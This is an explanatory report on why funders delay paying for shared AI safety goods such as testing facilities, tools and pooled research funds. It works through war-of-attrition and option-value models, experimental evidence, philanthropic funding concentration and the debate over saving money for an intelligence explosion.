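# Delay in funding shared AI safety goods: why funders wait and which mechanisms bring contributions forward

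## What shared AI safety goods are and why the timing of payment matters

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. A *shared safety good* is AI safety work that also benefits parties who did not pay for it. Economists call this a public good. It is non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut out those who did not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety with a stable climate and the eradication of disease, and finds a partial match. The knowledge produced by safety research often has both properties, but the computing power, money and specialist staff used in the research have neither.

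Each potential funder benefits from a shared AI safety good whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay first. Even when funders agree that a project is worth its cost, the money can come late or not at all.

Inspect, a toolkit for testing what AI models can do, is a shared safety good. The UK government's AI Security Institute released it as open source in May 2024. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to it since, and METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models, build on it. Apollo gave up its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build.

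Besides software, evaluators need a secure place to run untrusted code, a way to audit their calls to model providers, and the computing power to host models. The institute reports that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. A common testing facility would cover the cost once. Access to it would be what economists call a private good, because machine time used by one tester would be unavailable to others, and the owner could turn testers away or charge them a fee. But everyone would benefit from the output, which includes published results, better test methods and a lower chance that a dangerous model is released unexamined.

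The same institute's Alignment Project is an example of a pooled research fund. It pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The fund holds over £27m, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant-making platform Manifund keeps up to date. A company that gave nothing can use whatever the researchers publish.

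### Safety work that the payer keeps

Much safety work needs no joint funding, because the organisation that pays for it also gets the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. One of his examples is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay for extra safety training on its own data, which benefits only that agency. In Tsoy's analysis, competition generally pushes such firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its safety training benefits every firm downstream and its fees return only part of that benefit. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, where the harm spreads far beyond a firm's customers.

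Research is harder to sort. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and also considered which lines of research the companies had a reason to pursue. A summary of their findings, *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, names three lines of research that may progress slowly without outside money or effort: building deliberately flawed models to study the flaws, studying the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and designing systems that come with formal proofs of how they will behave. The list is more than two years old and company priorities may have changed, but the economic reason for such gaps is more lasting. Exploratory research has a large upfront cost and its results spill over to others, and *When Does Regulation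 by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives these as reasons to strongly suspect that too little of it is done.

### A $50m facility and five funders

Suppose a testing facility costs $50m and five funders each value it at $16m. For a company, that value might be the money it would save on its own testing. For a foundation, it is the amount of other good work it would give up to have the facility. Together the five value the facility at $80m, so building it leaves the group $30m better off. If they split the cost equally, each funder pays $10m and gains $6m overall.

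| Who pays | Each payer gives | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each non-payer | Gain of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | nothing | none | nothing | nothing |
| One funder | $50m | a loss of $34m | $16m | $30m |
| Four funders equally | $12.5m | $3.5m | $16m | $30m |
| All five equally | $10m | $6m | none | $30m |

If none of the five funders is paying, one that gives $10m alone gets no facility for its money, and one that gives the full $50m loses $34m, because the facility is worth $16m to it. Economists call a set of choices an *equilibrium* when no party can gain by changing only its own choice. "Nobody pays" is an equilibrium here, even though every funder would prefer that all five pay.

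That better outcome is an equilibrium too. If four funders have each put in $10m and the fifth withdraws, the total stops at $40m and the facility goes unbuilt. The fifth funder saves $10m but loses $16m. Its contribution is *pivotal*, meaning that the good would not exist without it. A funder that knows its contribution is pivotal has a good reason to pay. Much of raising money for a shared good is making contributions pivotal and making sure contributors know it.

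*Free-riding* means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it, and the table shows why a funder might try it. If four funders split the whole cost, the fifth gains $16m instead of $6m. Only one funder can do this. If two hold out, the other three would pay at most $48m between them, which is too little to fund the facility. A funder may therefore be delaying because it doubts that the others will pay, or because it expects them to pay without it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Real funders also value a facility differently and seldom know one another's figures, so they find it harder to predict what the others will do than in the example.

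### Single-payer goods and threshold goods

If the facility instead costs $12m, any one of the five funders would rather pay the whole bill, for a net gain of $4m, than go without. This makes it a *single-payer good*, a shared good cheap enough that at least one party would pay for all of it. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties in this position, and suggest that powerful states may be such a group for some kinds of AI safety. Funding can still be delayed because each funder would prefer that another one paid. This creates a waiting game that ends when one of them agrees to pay.

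The $50m facility is a *threshold good*, meaning it will exist only if total contributions reach a set amount that no party would supply alone. A funder willing to give its $10m may still hold back, because the money achieves nothing unless others contribute too.

The difference matters to anyone trying to end a delay, because news that another funder is close to committing can have opposite effects. It reassures backers of a threshold good, since the threshold is now more likely to be met, but gives potential funders of a single-payer good a reason to wait a little longer.

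The number of funders a project needs can differ from the number of research teams it needs. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish problems that one breakthrough, such as a new method of formal verification, can solve from problems that need broad effort, such as agreeing on common standards. Even so, a single breakthrough can cost far more than any one funder would pay, and a modest grant can cover the staff work behind a standard.

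### Who pays, and what holds them back

Philanthropic funders gain when the risk falls, whoever paid to reduce it. This makes them natural contributors, but it also lets them free-ride without guilt, because the money a foundation saves on the facility goes to its next-best grant. Their donors' interests and the staff time available to investigate proposals limit what they can fund.

Shared safety goods give AI companies tools that they would otherwise have to build, and reduce accidents involving their own products. But much of the harm from AI falls on other people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Competition for market share further weakens these incentives, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents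 joint safety research as one way out of the resulting race to the bottom. A company's contribution to a shared good also helps its rivals, but if they contribute too, none of them falls behind by paying.

Governments gain protection for their populations and a better view of what the companies are building. Because they can tax, they can fund things that bring them no revenue, as the UK did with Inspect. But a government may hold back on measures that could slow its own AI industry if it thinks rival states are not taking comparable ones. Elections can also undo a government's commitments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US executive order requiring companies that build powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, a rule that disappeared after a change of administration. A pledge from one government is therefore not secure funding for a facility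 that needs ten years of running costs.

### How concentrated the philanthropic money is

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It mainly distributes the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. The funders in Manifund's table gave about $566m in 2025, of which $409m (72%) came from Coefficient Giving. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85bn, including $1bn from Coefficient Giving (54%), $250m from the OpenAI Foundation and $200m from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Many of these figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Funding is also more concentrated among donors than the split by organisation suggests, because Moskovitz is providing $29m of the $63m that the separate Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended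 in its main 2026 round.

Most new money has come from established funders. The July edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. That could change. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $37bn to $100bn a year in potential new philanthropic spending across all causes, though only a fraction of that would reach AI safety.

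Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, argues in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that the field needs other funders for four reasons. First, Good Ventures declines some strong opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. Second, many organisations need a mix of backers to be credible, and many of the best want less than half of their money to come from any single source. Third, independent funders can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes, which it says include being slow to expand technical safety grants. Fourth, the field was small, with philanthropists giving roughly 20 times as much to climate work. For these reasons, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending.

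The organisation estimated that multiple itself, in an appeal for co-funders, and gave no calculation. The climate comparison is also out of date. It compared $9bn to $15bn of climate giving in 2023 with AI safety giving in 2024, and if climate giving has stayed level, Manifund's total for 2026 would lower the ratio to between five and eight. The argument about mixed funding is stronger, because it still applies if the same source gives more money. Coefficient Giving could afford to pay for a $50m facility by itself; this year it approved $160m for one new research organisation, Resolution. But if the facility protects its independence by taking no more than half its budget from any one funder, no funder can provide it alone, and a possible single-payer good becomes a threshold good. The rule also gives smaller funders some leverage. Coefficient Giving describes an implicit match, in which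 a dollar from someone else unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures.

### What delay costs

Suppose new kinds of AI model will make the $50m facility's equipment and methods obsolete four years from today. Each funder's $16m of benefit then arrives at $4m a year. A one-year delay cuts that benefit to $12m and the group's gain from $30m to $10m. After that delay, the facility can no longer be funded if one funder free-rides, because the other four would pay at most $48m. A delay of eighteen months reduces the group's gain to zero. Faster progress in AI shortens the facility's useful life and makes each month of delay more expensive.

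Funders also give their own reasons for hurrying. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking wrote that organisations need time to hire and plan, so resources received today are worth more than resources received in two years. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that elections and government policymaking create political opportunities that will have passed by the time later money arrives. Both posts argue for faster giving, and neither estimates how much is lost by waiting.

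Some waiting is sensible. A funder that holds off for three months may learn that the facility needs a different design, and the delay can do less harm than building the wrong thing. Economists call this the option value of waiting. Other delays have nothing to do with what anyone else might pay. In May 2026 a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this, pointing out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions after a month or two of work by temporary evaluators. The grantmaker replied that a good organisation can still be short of money for several reasons: it may be seeking other funders, its extra spending may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, it may have found room to grow only after its last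 grant, or it may be waiting in a queue that nobody has time to work through. Of these problems, a matching offer or a conditional pledge could solve only the search for other funders.

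## When any one funder could pay: estimating how long the standoff lasts

Suppose a tool for testing AI models costs $10m to build and is worth $4m a year to each of several funders. The tool is a single-payer good, and each funder holds off in the hope that another will pay. Economists call this a *war of attrition*, in which delay hurts every funder but the first to give in pays the $10m. Biologists developed the model to explain fights between animals, and economists have since applied it to strikes, price wars and overdue budget reforms. It is useful to fundraisers mainly because they can roughly estimate how long the standoff will last from a few numbers.

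### Deriving the expected delay

A tool costs c and would give each of n identical funders a benefit of b per year. The discount rate r is the rate at which a funder marks down money that arrives later. All the funders know these figures. Once one funder pays for the tool, all of them have it permanently. They cannot make a binding agreement to share the cost.

A funder that waits goes without the tool, which costs it b a year, but keeps its money for longer, which is worth rc a year. Waiting therefore costs b − rc a year. For the $10m tool at a discount rate of 5%, that is $4m minus $0.5m, or $3.5m a year (a little under $10,000 a day).

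In return for waiting, the funder gets a chance that someone else will pay first and save it the whole cost, c. Let λ be the rate at which each funder gives in and pays. If λ is 0.35 a year, for example, a funder has about a 3% chance of giving in during any month. The other n − 1 funders together give in at the rate (n − 1)λ, so waiting saves the funder an expected (n − 1)λc a year.

In equilibrium these two amounts must be equal. If waiting were worth more than it cost, every funder would wait, nobody would give in, and waiting would be worth nothing. If it cost more than it was worth, every funder would pay at once, and each would then wish it had left the bill to the others. So:

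(n − 1)λc = b − rc

A more general version of this condition, for parties with different costs and values, is the starting point of Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*. Solving it for λ gives (b − rc) / ((n − 1)c). Any one of the n funders can end the standoff, so it ends at the rate nλ, and the average wait is 1 divided by that rate:

expected delay = ((n − 1)/n) × c/(b − rc)

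For the $10m tool, c/(b − rc) is 10/3.5, or about 2.9 years.

| Number of funders | Each funder's rate of giving in, per year | Combined rate, per year | Expected delay | Chance that nobody has paid after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.4 years | 12% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 2.3 years | 27% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 2.7 years | 33% |
| Very many | close to zero | 0.35 | 2.9 years | 35% |

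The wait gets longer as the number of funders grows. A funder will hold out only if the others give in at a combined rate of 0.35 a year. With two funders, each must therefore give in at a rate of 0.35, which makes the total rate 0.70. With five, the rates of any four must add up to 0.35, so each funder gives in at a rate of about 0.09 and the total falls to 0.44.

Each funder is indifferent between waiting and paying today, so on average it ends up no better off than if it had paid the whole bill on the first day. Five funders in a standoff therefore do as badly as if each had bought its own copy of the tool, and together they lose $40m compared with having one of them pay at once.

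In the formula, n counts only funders that would pay the whole bill rather than go without. A foundation with $2m to spend doesn't count, because it couldn't cover the cost alone. The estimate depends heavily on cost and benefit. If a grant from elsewhere halved the cost of the tool, the expected delay with five funders would fall from 2.3 years to 1.1, and doubling the yearly benefit would have the same effect. The discount rate matters less. Raising it to 10% lengthens the delay to 2.7 years, because holding on to the money is then worth more.

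### Tools that go out of date

The estimate assumes that the tool stays useful forever. Suppose new kinds of AI model will make it obsolete in four years. Funders still give in at the same rate, but only while the tool has enough useful life left to justify its cost. At $4m a year, it needs about 2.7 years of use, so nobody will pay after 16 months. The chance that every funder is still holding out at that point is 39% with two funders and 56% with five. In that case the tool never gets built, even though any of the funders would have gained by paying for it on the first day.

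Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) showed in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* that a limited life has a very different effect if the funders are not identical. Suppose that one of the five, Funder A, values the tool at $5m a year instead of $4m. Funder A would be willing to pay until month 22, but the others only until month 16. After month 16, A knows that nobody else will pay, so it pays immediately. Shortly before month 16, the others expect this and prefer to wait for A. But then A has no reason to wait either, because nobody else will pay. The same argument applies to each earlier week, back to today, so Funder A pays at once.

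In general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays. If those ratios are equal, the payer is the most impatient party or the one that will use the good for longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski give the example of an academic department looking for a chair, where professors close to retirement have the least reason to volunteer. A foundation that plans to spend all its money and close within two years is in a similar position.

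This argument works only if there is an end date and every funder knows every other funder's figures and follows a long chain of reasoning. Bilodeau and Slivinski find that if the tool never goes out of date, any of the funders could be the one that pays at once, as long as everyone expects it to. The formula for the delay applies when no funder is the obvious one to pay.

### When funders don't know one another's figures

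Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, were the first to analyze a shared good as a waiting game with private information. In their model, everyone values the good equally, but the cost of supplying it differs between parties, and each knows only its own. Parties with higher costs wait longer, so the one with the lowest cost supplies the good. This is the efficient choice of supplier, but the delay is wasteful.

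In a larger group, each party waits longer because it has more others to rely on, but the group is also more likely to include someone with a very low cost or a very high value for the good. Li extends Bliss and Nalebuff's result to groups whose members differ in how much they might value the good. As the group grows, the share of the good's value lost to waiting approaches the cost divided by the highest value any member could place on it. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit of $4m a year for ever is worth $80m today. If nobody could value the tool at more than that, a large group loses 12.5% of the tool's value, which corresponds to the 2.9-year delay in the table. If one type of funder might value it at $400m, the loss is 2.5% and the expected delay is about six months.

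Li's result suggests that a fundraiser should approach a funder that might care about the tool much more than the others do, because adding such a funder reduces the loss. A new funder with ordinary interest may speed things up by paying, but it also encourages the others to wait longer. In one version of the model, where every value up to a funder's maximum is equally likely, these two effects cancel exactly.

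### When one funder is far larger than the rest

Coefficient Giving is far larger than any other philanthropic funder of AI safety. In these models, how soon a funder gives in depends on how much it gains from the good relative to the cost, so a big budget doesn't by itself make a funder give in sooner. But a funder whose grantees would all use a testing tool probably gains more from it than a small foundation does.

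Suppose the $10m tool is worth $20m a year to a large funder and $4m a year to a small one. Under the indifference condition, the small funder must give in at a rate of 1.95 a year, because the large funder would keep waiting only if the small one were likely to pay soon. The large funder gives in at a rate of just 0.35 a year, so the small funder would end up paying 85% of the time. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls this kind of prediction implausible, and the formula should not be used for funders this unequal.

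Theorists who have looked for a better answer mostly conclude that the weaker side gives in immediately or almost immediately. For a shared good, the weaker side is the large funder, because it loses more by waiting. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, studied two sides with privately known values and added a small complication to the standard model, such as a time limit or a slight chance that one side can never quit. The side believed to be weaker then almost always gives in at the start, even if it is really the stronger one. Myatt notes that a war of attrition therefore can't by itself explain long delays. When the complication is larger, the weaker side gives in quickly but not instantly, and sides that look nearly equal still fight. Gieczewski lets the losses from fighting change over time and finds a similar pattern. If conditions change very slowly,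 the stronger side wins at once, but evenly matched sides still delay. The question is not settled, because *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* describes an equilibrium in which two unequal firms do hold out against each other.

Li's model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose four small funders each value the tool at between $0 and $80m in total, and a large funder values it at between $0 and $400m, with every amount in each range equally likely. The large funder pays on the first day if its value is above $80m, which happens 80% of the time. Otherwise, it joins the others in the waiting game.

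The large funder pays early partly because the small funders think it cares a great deal. That belief makes them wait longer, so the large funder has less to gain by waiting. The large funder therefore has a reason to seem less interested than it is, and a fundraiser has a reason to make that interest widely known.

Li illustrates this with the Golden Triangle, a drug-trafficking region on the borders of Thailand, Laos and Myanmar. China had left policing there to those three countries until October 2011, when attackers killed 13 crew members on two Chinese cargo ships on the Mekong River. China then took the lead, and joint river patrols began within months. Li suggests the attack raised the value China could place on security in the region above anyone else's. This is one case, and other explanations are possible, but it fits the theory.

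If a $10m tool has gone unfunded for two years and one funder would clearly gain far more from it than the rest, another cause is more likely than a standoff. The large funder's staff may not have had time to look at the proposal, or the tool's makers may limit how much they take from any one source. Standoffs are more likely among funders who would gain about the same amount, such as three AI companies with similar products and testing needs.

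### What happens in the laboratory

Two experiments tested pairs of people who each knew only their own cost. In one, *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010), nearly 200 participants played 3,800 games as firms in a market with room for only one. Each firm earned 100 points a second while both stayed and 400 once the other had left. Each also had its own cost per second, more than 100 for most players. After ten rounds of practice, the player with the higher cost left first in 76% of pairs, and nearly always when the costs were far apart. The median gap between actual and predicted leaving times was zero.

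Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that people gave in earlier than predicted. Their participants played 24 rounds for a prize of 100 points, paying a private cost for every second they held out, and whoever quit first lost the prize. In the version they analysed most closely, the cost was between 2.2 and 4.4 points a second. With a clock running on the screen, participants held out for about 18% less time than predicted, and practice did not bring them closer to the prediction. When they had to fix their quitting time in advance, the shortfall was only 8%, which could have been chance. Risk aversion may be part of the reason, since Hörisch and Kirchkamp calculate that risk-averse players should quit sooner. A foundation with hundreds of grants has less reason to fear one bad result than a student playing for small sums, so it may hold out longer.

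The prediction that the obvious payer gives in at once did poorly in an earlier experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, which Oprea and colleagues describe. The three players knew everything about one another's costs and benefits, yet the player who should have volunteered immediately was the one who volunteered only 41% of the time. A fundraiser who has identified the funder with the most to gain therefore can't just wait for that funder to realize it should pay.

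Experiments also cast doubt on the prediction that larger groups wait longer. In *Can Communication Mitigate Strategic Delays in Investment Timing?* (Mermer, Onderstal and Sonnemans, 2023), 160 participants chose when to invest in a project, on a scale from 0 (at once) to 100 (never). The earliest investor bore the cost and everyone in the group shared the benefit, which shrank with delay. In theory, pairs should have waited until 33 on average and groups of four until 43, but the groups of four invested sooner than the pairs.

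*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) offers an explanation, based on an experiment in which one participant lost money steadily until someone else paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. One, two or four people could help. Most people who were the only possible helper acted immediately. In larger groups each person waited longer, as the theory predicts, but help still came sooner. About 30% of participants never helped. At that rate, a lone helper has a 30% chance of being someone who never helps, while the chance that all four members of a group are such people is under 1%. Larger groups did better because they were more likely to include someone willing to act early.

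The same may be true of AI funders, because they differ in their aims as well as their budgets. The increase from 1.4 to 2.3 years in the table therefore applies to adding funders who are all alike. Adding one with different priorities could shorten the wait.

Talking helped pairs more than larger groups. When Mermer and colleagues let participants chat before choosing, the average delay in pairs fell by about 40%. In groups of four it fell by half in the first round, but the effect did not last, because some people stayed out of the chat and left the investing to others. This is probably the finding that matters most for AI safety, where the main funders know one another and can easily call each other. Two funders may settle who pays in a single call, but a group of five may not if one of them declines to join.

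These experiments used strangers, small sums and waits of seconds or minutes. Real funders deal with one another for years, and one that always leaves others to pay may find fewer partners for its own projects. They also answer to boards and can split a bill if they agree on the shares. These differences should shorten most standoffs. Most evidence from outside the laboratory concerns a different kind of waiting. For example, *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi 2013) fits a model of this type to American cinemas from 1949 to 1955, when television was taking their audiences and owners were waiting for rivals to close. For a single-payer AI safety good with several similar funders, the formula is best read as a rough upper estimate of the delay.

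### When funders race to pay first

In a war of attrition, every party would rather someone else paid. This stops being true if the payer gets something the others don't, such as public credit or control over how a standard is written. Bilodeau and Slivinski note that a university department has no trouble finding a chair if the job comes with enough perks, such as higher pay and less teaching. They add that someone might run for the post to keep a colleague from getting it.

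The delay calculation can include these benefits. Suppose the funder that pays for the $10m tool gains credit worth $4m to it, while each of the others loses $3m because the payer designs the tool to suit itself. A funder is then only $3m better off if someone else pays than if it pays itself, down from $10m. Waiting also costs slightly more, at $3.7m a year, because postponing a smaller net bill saves less. With five funders, the expected delay falls from 2.3 years to about eight months.

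If credit and influence together are worth more than $10m, every funder wants to pay first. Economists call this a *preemption game*. It is most likely where early payers can shape rules that others will have to follow, as the founders of an industry standards body might. In their haste, funders may pay before the design is ready, or two of them may build competing versions of something that is useful only if everyone shares it.

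A fundraiser facing a standoff can encourage someone to pay first by offering public recognition or a seat on the board. Recognition is usually safer, because giving a funder control can make the good less valuable to everyone else. AI companies, for example, may not trust a testing tool if a competitor decides what it measures.

Funders' reactions to news about one another are a good clue to which game they are playing. In a standoff, funders who hear that another may be about to pay will postpone meetings and ask to hear back once it has decided. In a race, funders who hear the same rumour make their offers sooner and start asking about founding status and who will write the technical specification. Backers of a threshold good also move faster when they hear such news, so the fundraiser should first ask each funder in private whether it would pay the whole bill if nobody else did.

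Another test is to offer a funder the chance to pay anonymously, with no say in the design. If a keen funder then loses interest, it probably wanted credit or influence. If a funder's timetable stays the same whatever it hears about the others, the delay probably has an internal cause, such as a backlog of proposals or a question about the design that it wants answered first.

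## Deciding whether waiting is justified

A funder that asks for another six months may want better information about the project, or it may be holding out in the hope that someone else will pay (a war of attrition). The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because both lead to requests for more time and documents. Asking the funder in private what it would do if nobody else ever paid helps distinguish them. A funder that needs information would still wait, while one that was holding out would pay.

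### What a year of information is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used the case of wild land to develop the option value of waiting, which is the gain from deciding later with better information. A developer who builds on wilderness can't restore it, so leaving it alone for now has extra value if people will later know more about what it is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two approaches relate. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for this kind of value: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn more before deciding.

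Most grants meet the first two conditions, since a research team can't hand back salaries it has already paid. The funder needs to check each time whether it will learn anything by waiting.

Suppose a $10m grant would develop a new method of testing AI models. The method is equally likely to be worth $30m or nothing, and the funder will learn which in a year, when a new generation of models is due. If the funder pays today, it spends $10m on something worth $15m on average, for an expected gain of $5m. If it waits, it pays only if the method works. It then has a 50% chance of gaining $20m, for an expected gain of $10m. The option value of waiting is the $5m difference, which equals the $10m grant multiplied by the 50% chance of wasting it.

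Waiting also destroys value, because the funder gets the method a year later. If the delay removes a fraction d of the $30m, the expected gain from waiting is:

½ × (30(1 − d) − 10) = 10 − 15d

This is more than $5m only if d is less than one third. If a method will be obsolete in four years, a one-year delay loses a quarter of its value, so the funder should wait, though only just. If it will be obsolete in two and a half years, the same delay loses 40%, so the funder should pay now.

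The limit depends heavily on how confident the funder already is. If the chance of success is p, the cost is c and the value is V, waiting is better when pVd is less than (1 − p)c.

| Chance that the grant succeeds | Expected gain from paying today | Largest loss from delay at which waiting still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $17m | 4% |
| 70% | $11m | 14% |
| 50% | $5m | 33% |
| 40% | $2m | 50% |

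A funder that is already 90% sure can therefore justify only a very short wait. Less reliable information also justifies less waiting. If the new models give only a hint that is right three times out of four, the funder would pay after a good hint and keep its money after a bad one, and the largest acceptable loss falls from 33% to 11%. If the hint is right less than two thirds of the time, waiting for it has no value, because the funder would do better to pay even after a bad hint.

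Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours delay because a wilderness left alone can still be developed later. In AI safety, the delay itself may be irreversible. If a government settles its rules on model testing in June, a facility that opens in September can't inform them, so waiting loses close to 100% of the facility's value for that decision.

### When the information depends on someone else's grant

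In the example, the funder learns about the method whether or not anyone pays for it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher's original result assumed it. But much of what funders want to know about a safety project, such as whether a new research team can deliver, becomes clear only after somebody funds it.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, model investors who can learn from each other's decisions. Each player has some private information about whether conditions are good. Its payoff depends only on those conditions and its own choice, so nobody can free-ride on anyone else's investment. But a player that invests reveals that it had reason to be optimistic, so players wait to see what the others do. This delay is wasteful because it reduces the players'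 payoffs.

With grants, funders can also learn from how the first project turns out. Suppose five funders are each considering a $10m grant to a different team, and all the teams would use the same untried method. The method will work for all of them or for none, again with equal odds, and each grant is worth $30m if it works. Everyone learns whether the method works within a year of the first grant, and delaying a grant by a year reduces that value by 10%.

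A funder that pays today expects to gain $5m, compared with $8.5m if it waits and another funder runs the test. But if everyone waits, they will know no more next year than they do now, and a grant made then has an expected gain of only $3.5m. Waiting and paying today have the same expected gain when there is a 30% chance that another funder will go first, since 0.3 × 8.5 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 5.

With two funders, each then has a 30% chance of paying in the first year, and the chance that at least one of them runs the test is 51%. With five funders, each has about a 9% chance of paying, and the chance of a test falls to 36%. With twenty, the chance of a test is 31%. Chamley and Gale find something similar in their own model, where once there are enough players, adding more only increases the number who delay.

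If one of the five funders ran the test immediately and the other four waited for the result, the five would expect to gain $39m in total, compared with $25m in the standoff. They could avoid most of this loss if each of the four paid the tester $0.7m, which would give each of the five an expected gain of $7.8m. A fundraiser who hears several funders say they want to see results first should therefore ask them to share the cost of a pilot.

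These results are theoretical, and unlike Chamley and Gale's players, AI safety funders can ask one another what they think of a project, so they can learn of a favourable private opinion before anyone acts on it. But talking doesn't help when the evidence doesn't exist yet, and even a completed grant may reveal little about its effect on the largest risks. According to the book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, some of the dangers that concern these funders may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback on what works. A pilot can show whether a team hires well and whether AI companies use its tools, but probably not whether those tools would prevent a catastrophe.

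An advantage to going first can offset the wish to wait and learn from others. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003) model two firms, where the first to invest gains market share and the second learns from the first. The firms race to invest if the first mover's advantage is larger, and each waits for the other if the second mover's is larger. Mason and Weeds (2003) find that competition to be first reduces the option value of waiting and may eliminate it. Giving the first funder credit or influence, which can end a standoff, may therefore also bring in a funder that would otherwise have waited for evidence.

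### The dispute over saving money for later

In a July 2026 podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at the organisation Forethought, argued for waiting years rather than months. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely rapid progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They think large donors should invest now and spend most of their money once that period has begun.

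*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply on behalf of Manifund, reports that a draft by MacAskill estimated a large donor might want to give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's own figure is 30–50%. For a donor with $1bn, MacAskill's figure comes to $50m over a little more than three years, and Manifund's to $300m–$500m. The lower amount would pay for one $50m testing facility and nothing else. Forethought had not published the draft by late November 2026, so outsiders can't check how MacAskill reached 5%.

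The case for saving starts with investment returns. MacAskill and Davidson think that donors who take very rapid AI progress seriously should expect their investments to grow 10 to 100 times, and that markets have not yet priced this in. Dickens's *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) is more cautious and generally assumes returns of 5% a year after inflation. A commenter on the post argued for 50–100% a year, based on the record of specialist AI funds. Dickens replied that strong returns over three to five years are, if anything, weak evidence of poor returns afterwards, because other investors can see the same record.

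High returns alone don't justify waiting, because other donors will get them too. Carol N points out that many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. In her example, a donor could give $1bn this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If it waits until its money has grown tenfold, the $100bn a year expected from new donors will also have grown tenfold, so the donor's $10bn would be 1% of a $1tn total. If a donor's impact is proportional to its share of the funding, waiting reduces that impact by 98%.

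The example exaggerates the fall because it compares roughly what AI safety receives this year ($2bn) with the top of the range that PierreChuzeville cited for new giving to all causes ($100bn). If a tenth of the new money went to AI safety, the donor's share would fall from 50% to about 10%. That is still a large fall, and it would be the same at any rate of return, provided that everyone earns that rate.

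Measuring impact by share is also only a rule of thumb. A donor whose money grows tenfold does better by waiting if each dollar will still be more than a tenth as useful as it is now. MacAskill and Davidson give reasons to expect this. AI systems that can replace human staff would remove the hiring problems that stop organisations growing quickly. Intellectual work would become cheap, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions would find bargains.

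Carol N doubts that money can replace time in this way. Organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and grantmakers need time to see which of their grants succeeded. Forethought acknowledges a similar weakness in its own case, since expanding philanthropy may depend on real-world learning that AI labour cannot speed up. The two sides disagree less than their percentages suggest. MacAskill thinks the best uses of money often include spending now so that donors can give more, and more effectively, later. Carol N replies that this describes much of ordinary giving, because a grant today also builds an organisation that can use larger grants in future.

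MacAskill and Carol N also disagree about how much money good projects could use today. MacAskill sees good opportunities for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N gives political spending as one way to use much more, and suggests giving $100m to Manifund's regranting programme, which lets selected individuals make grants with other people's money. Manifund has an interest in that suggestion.

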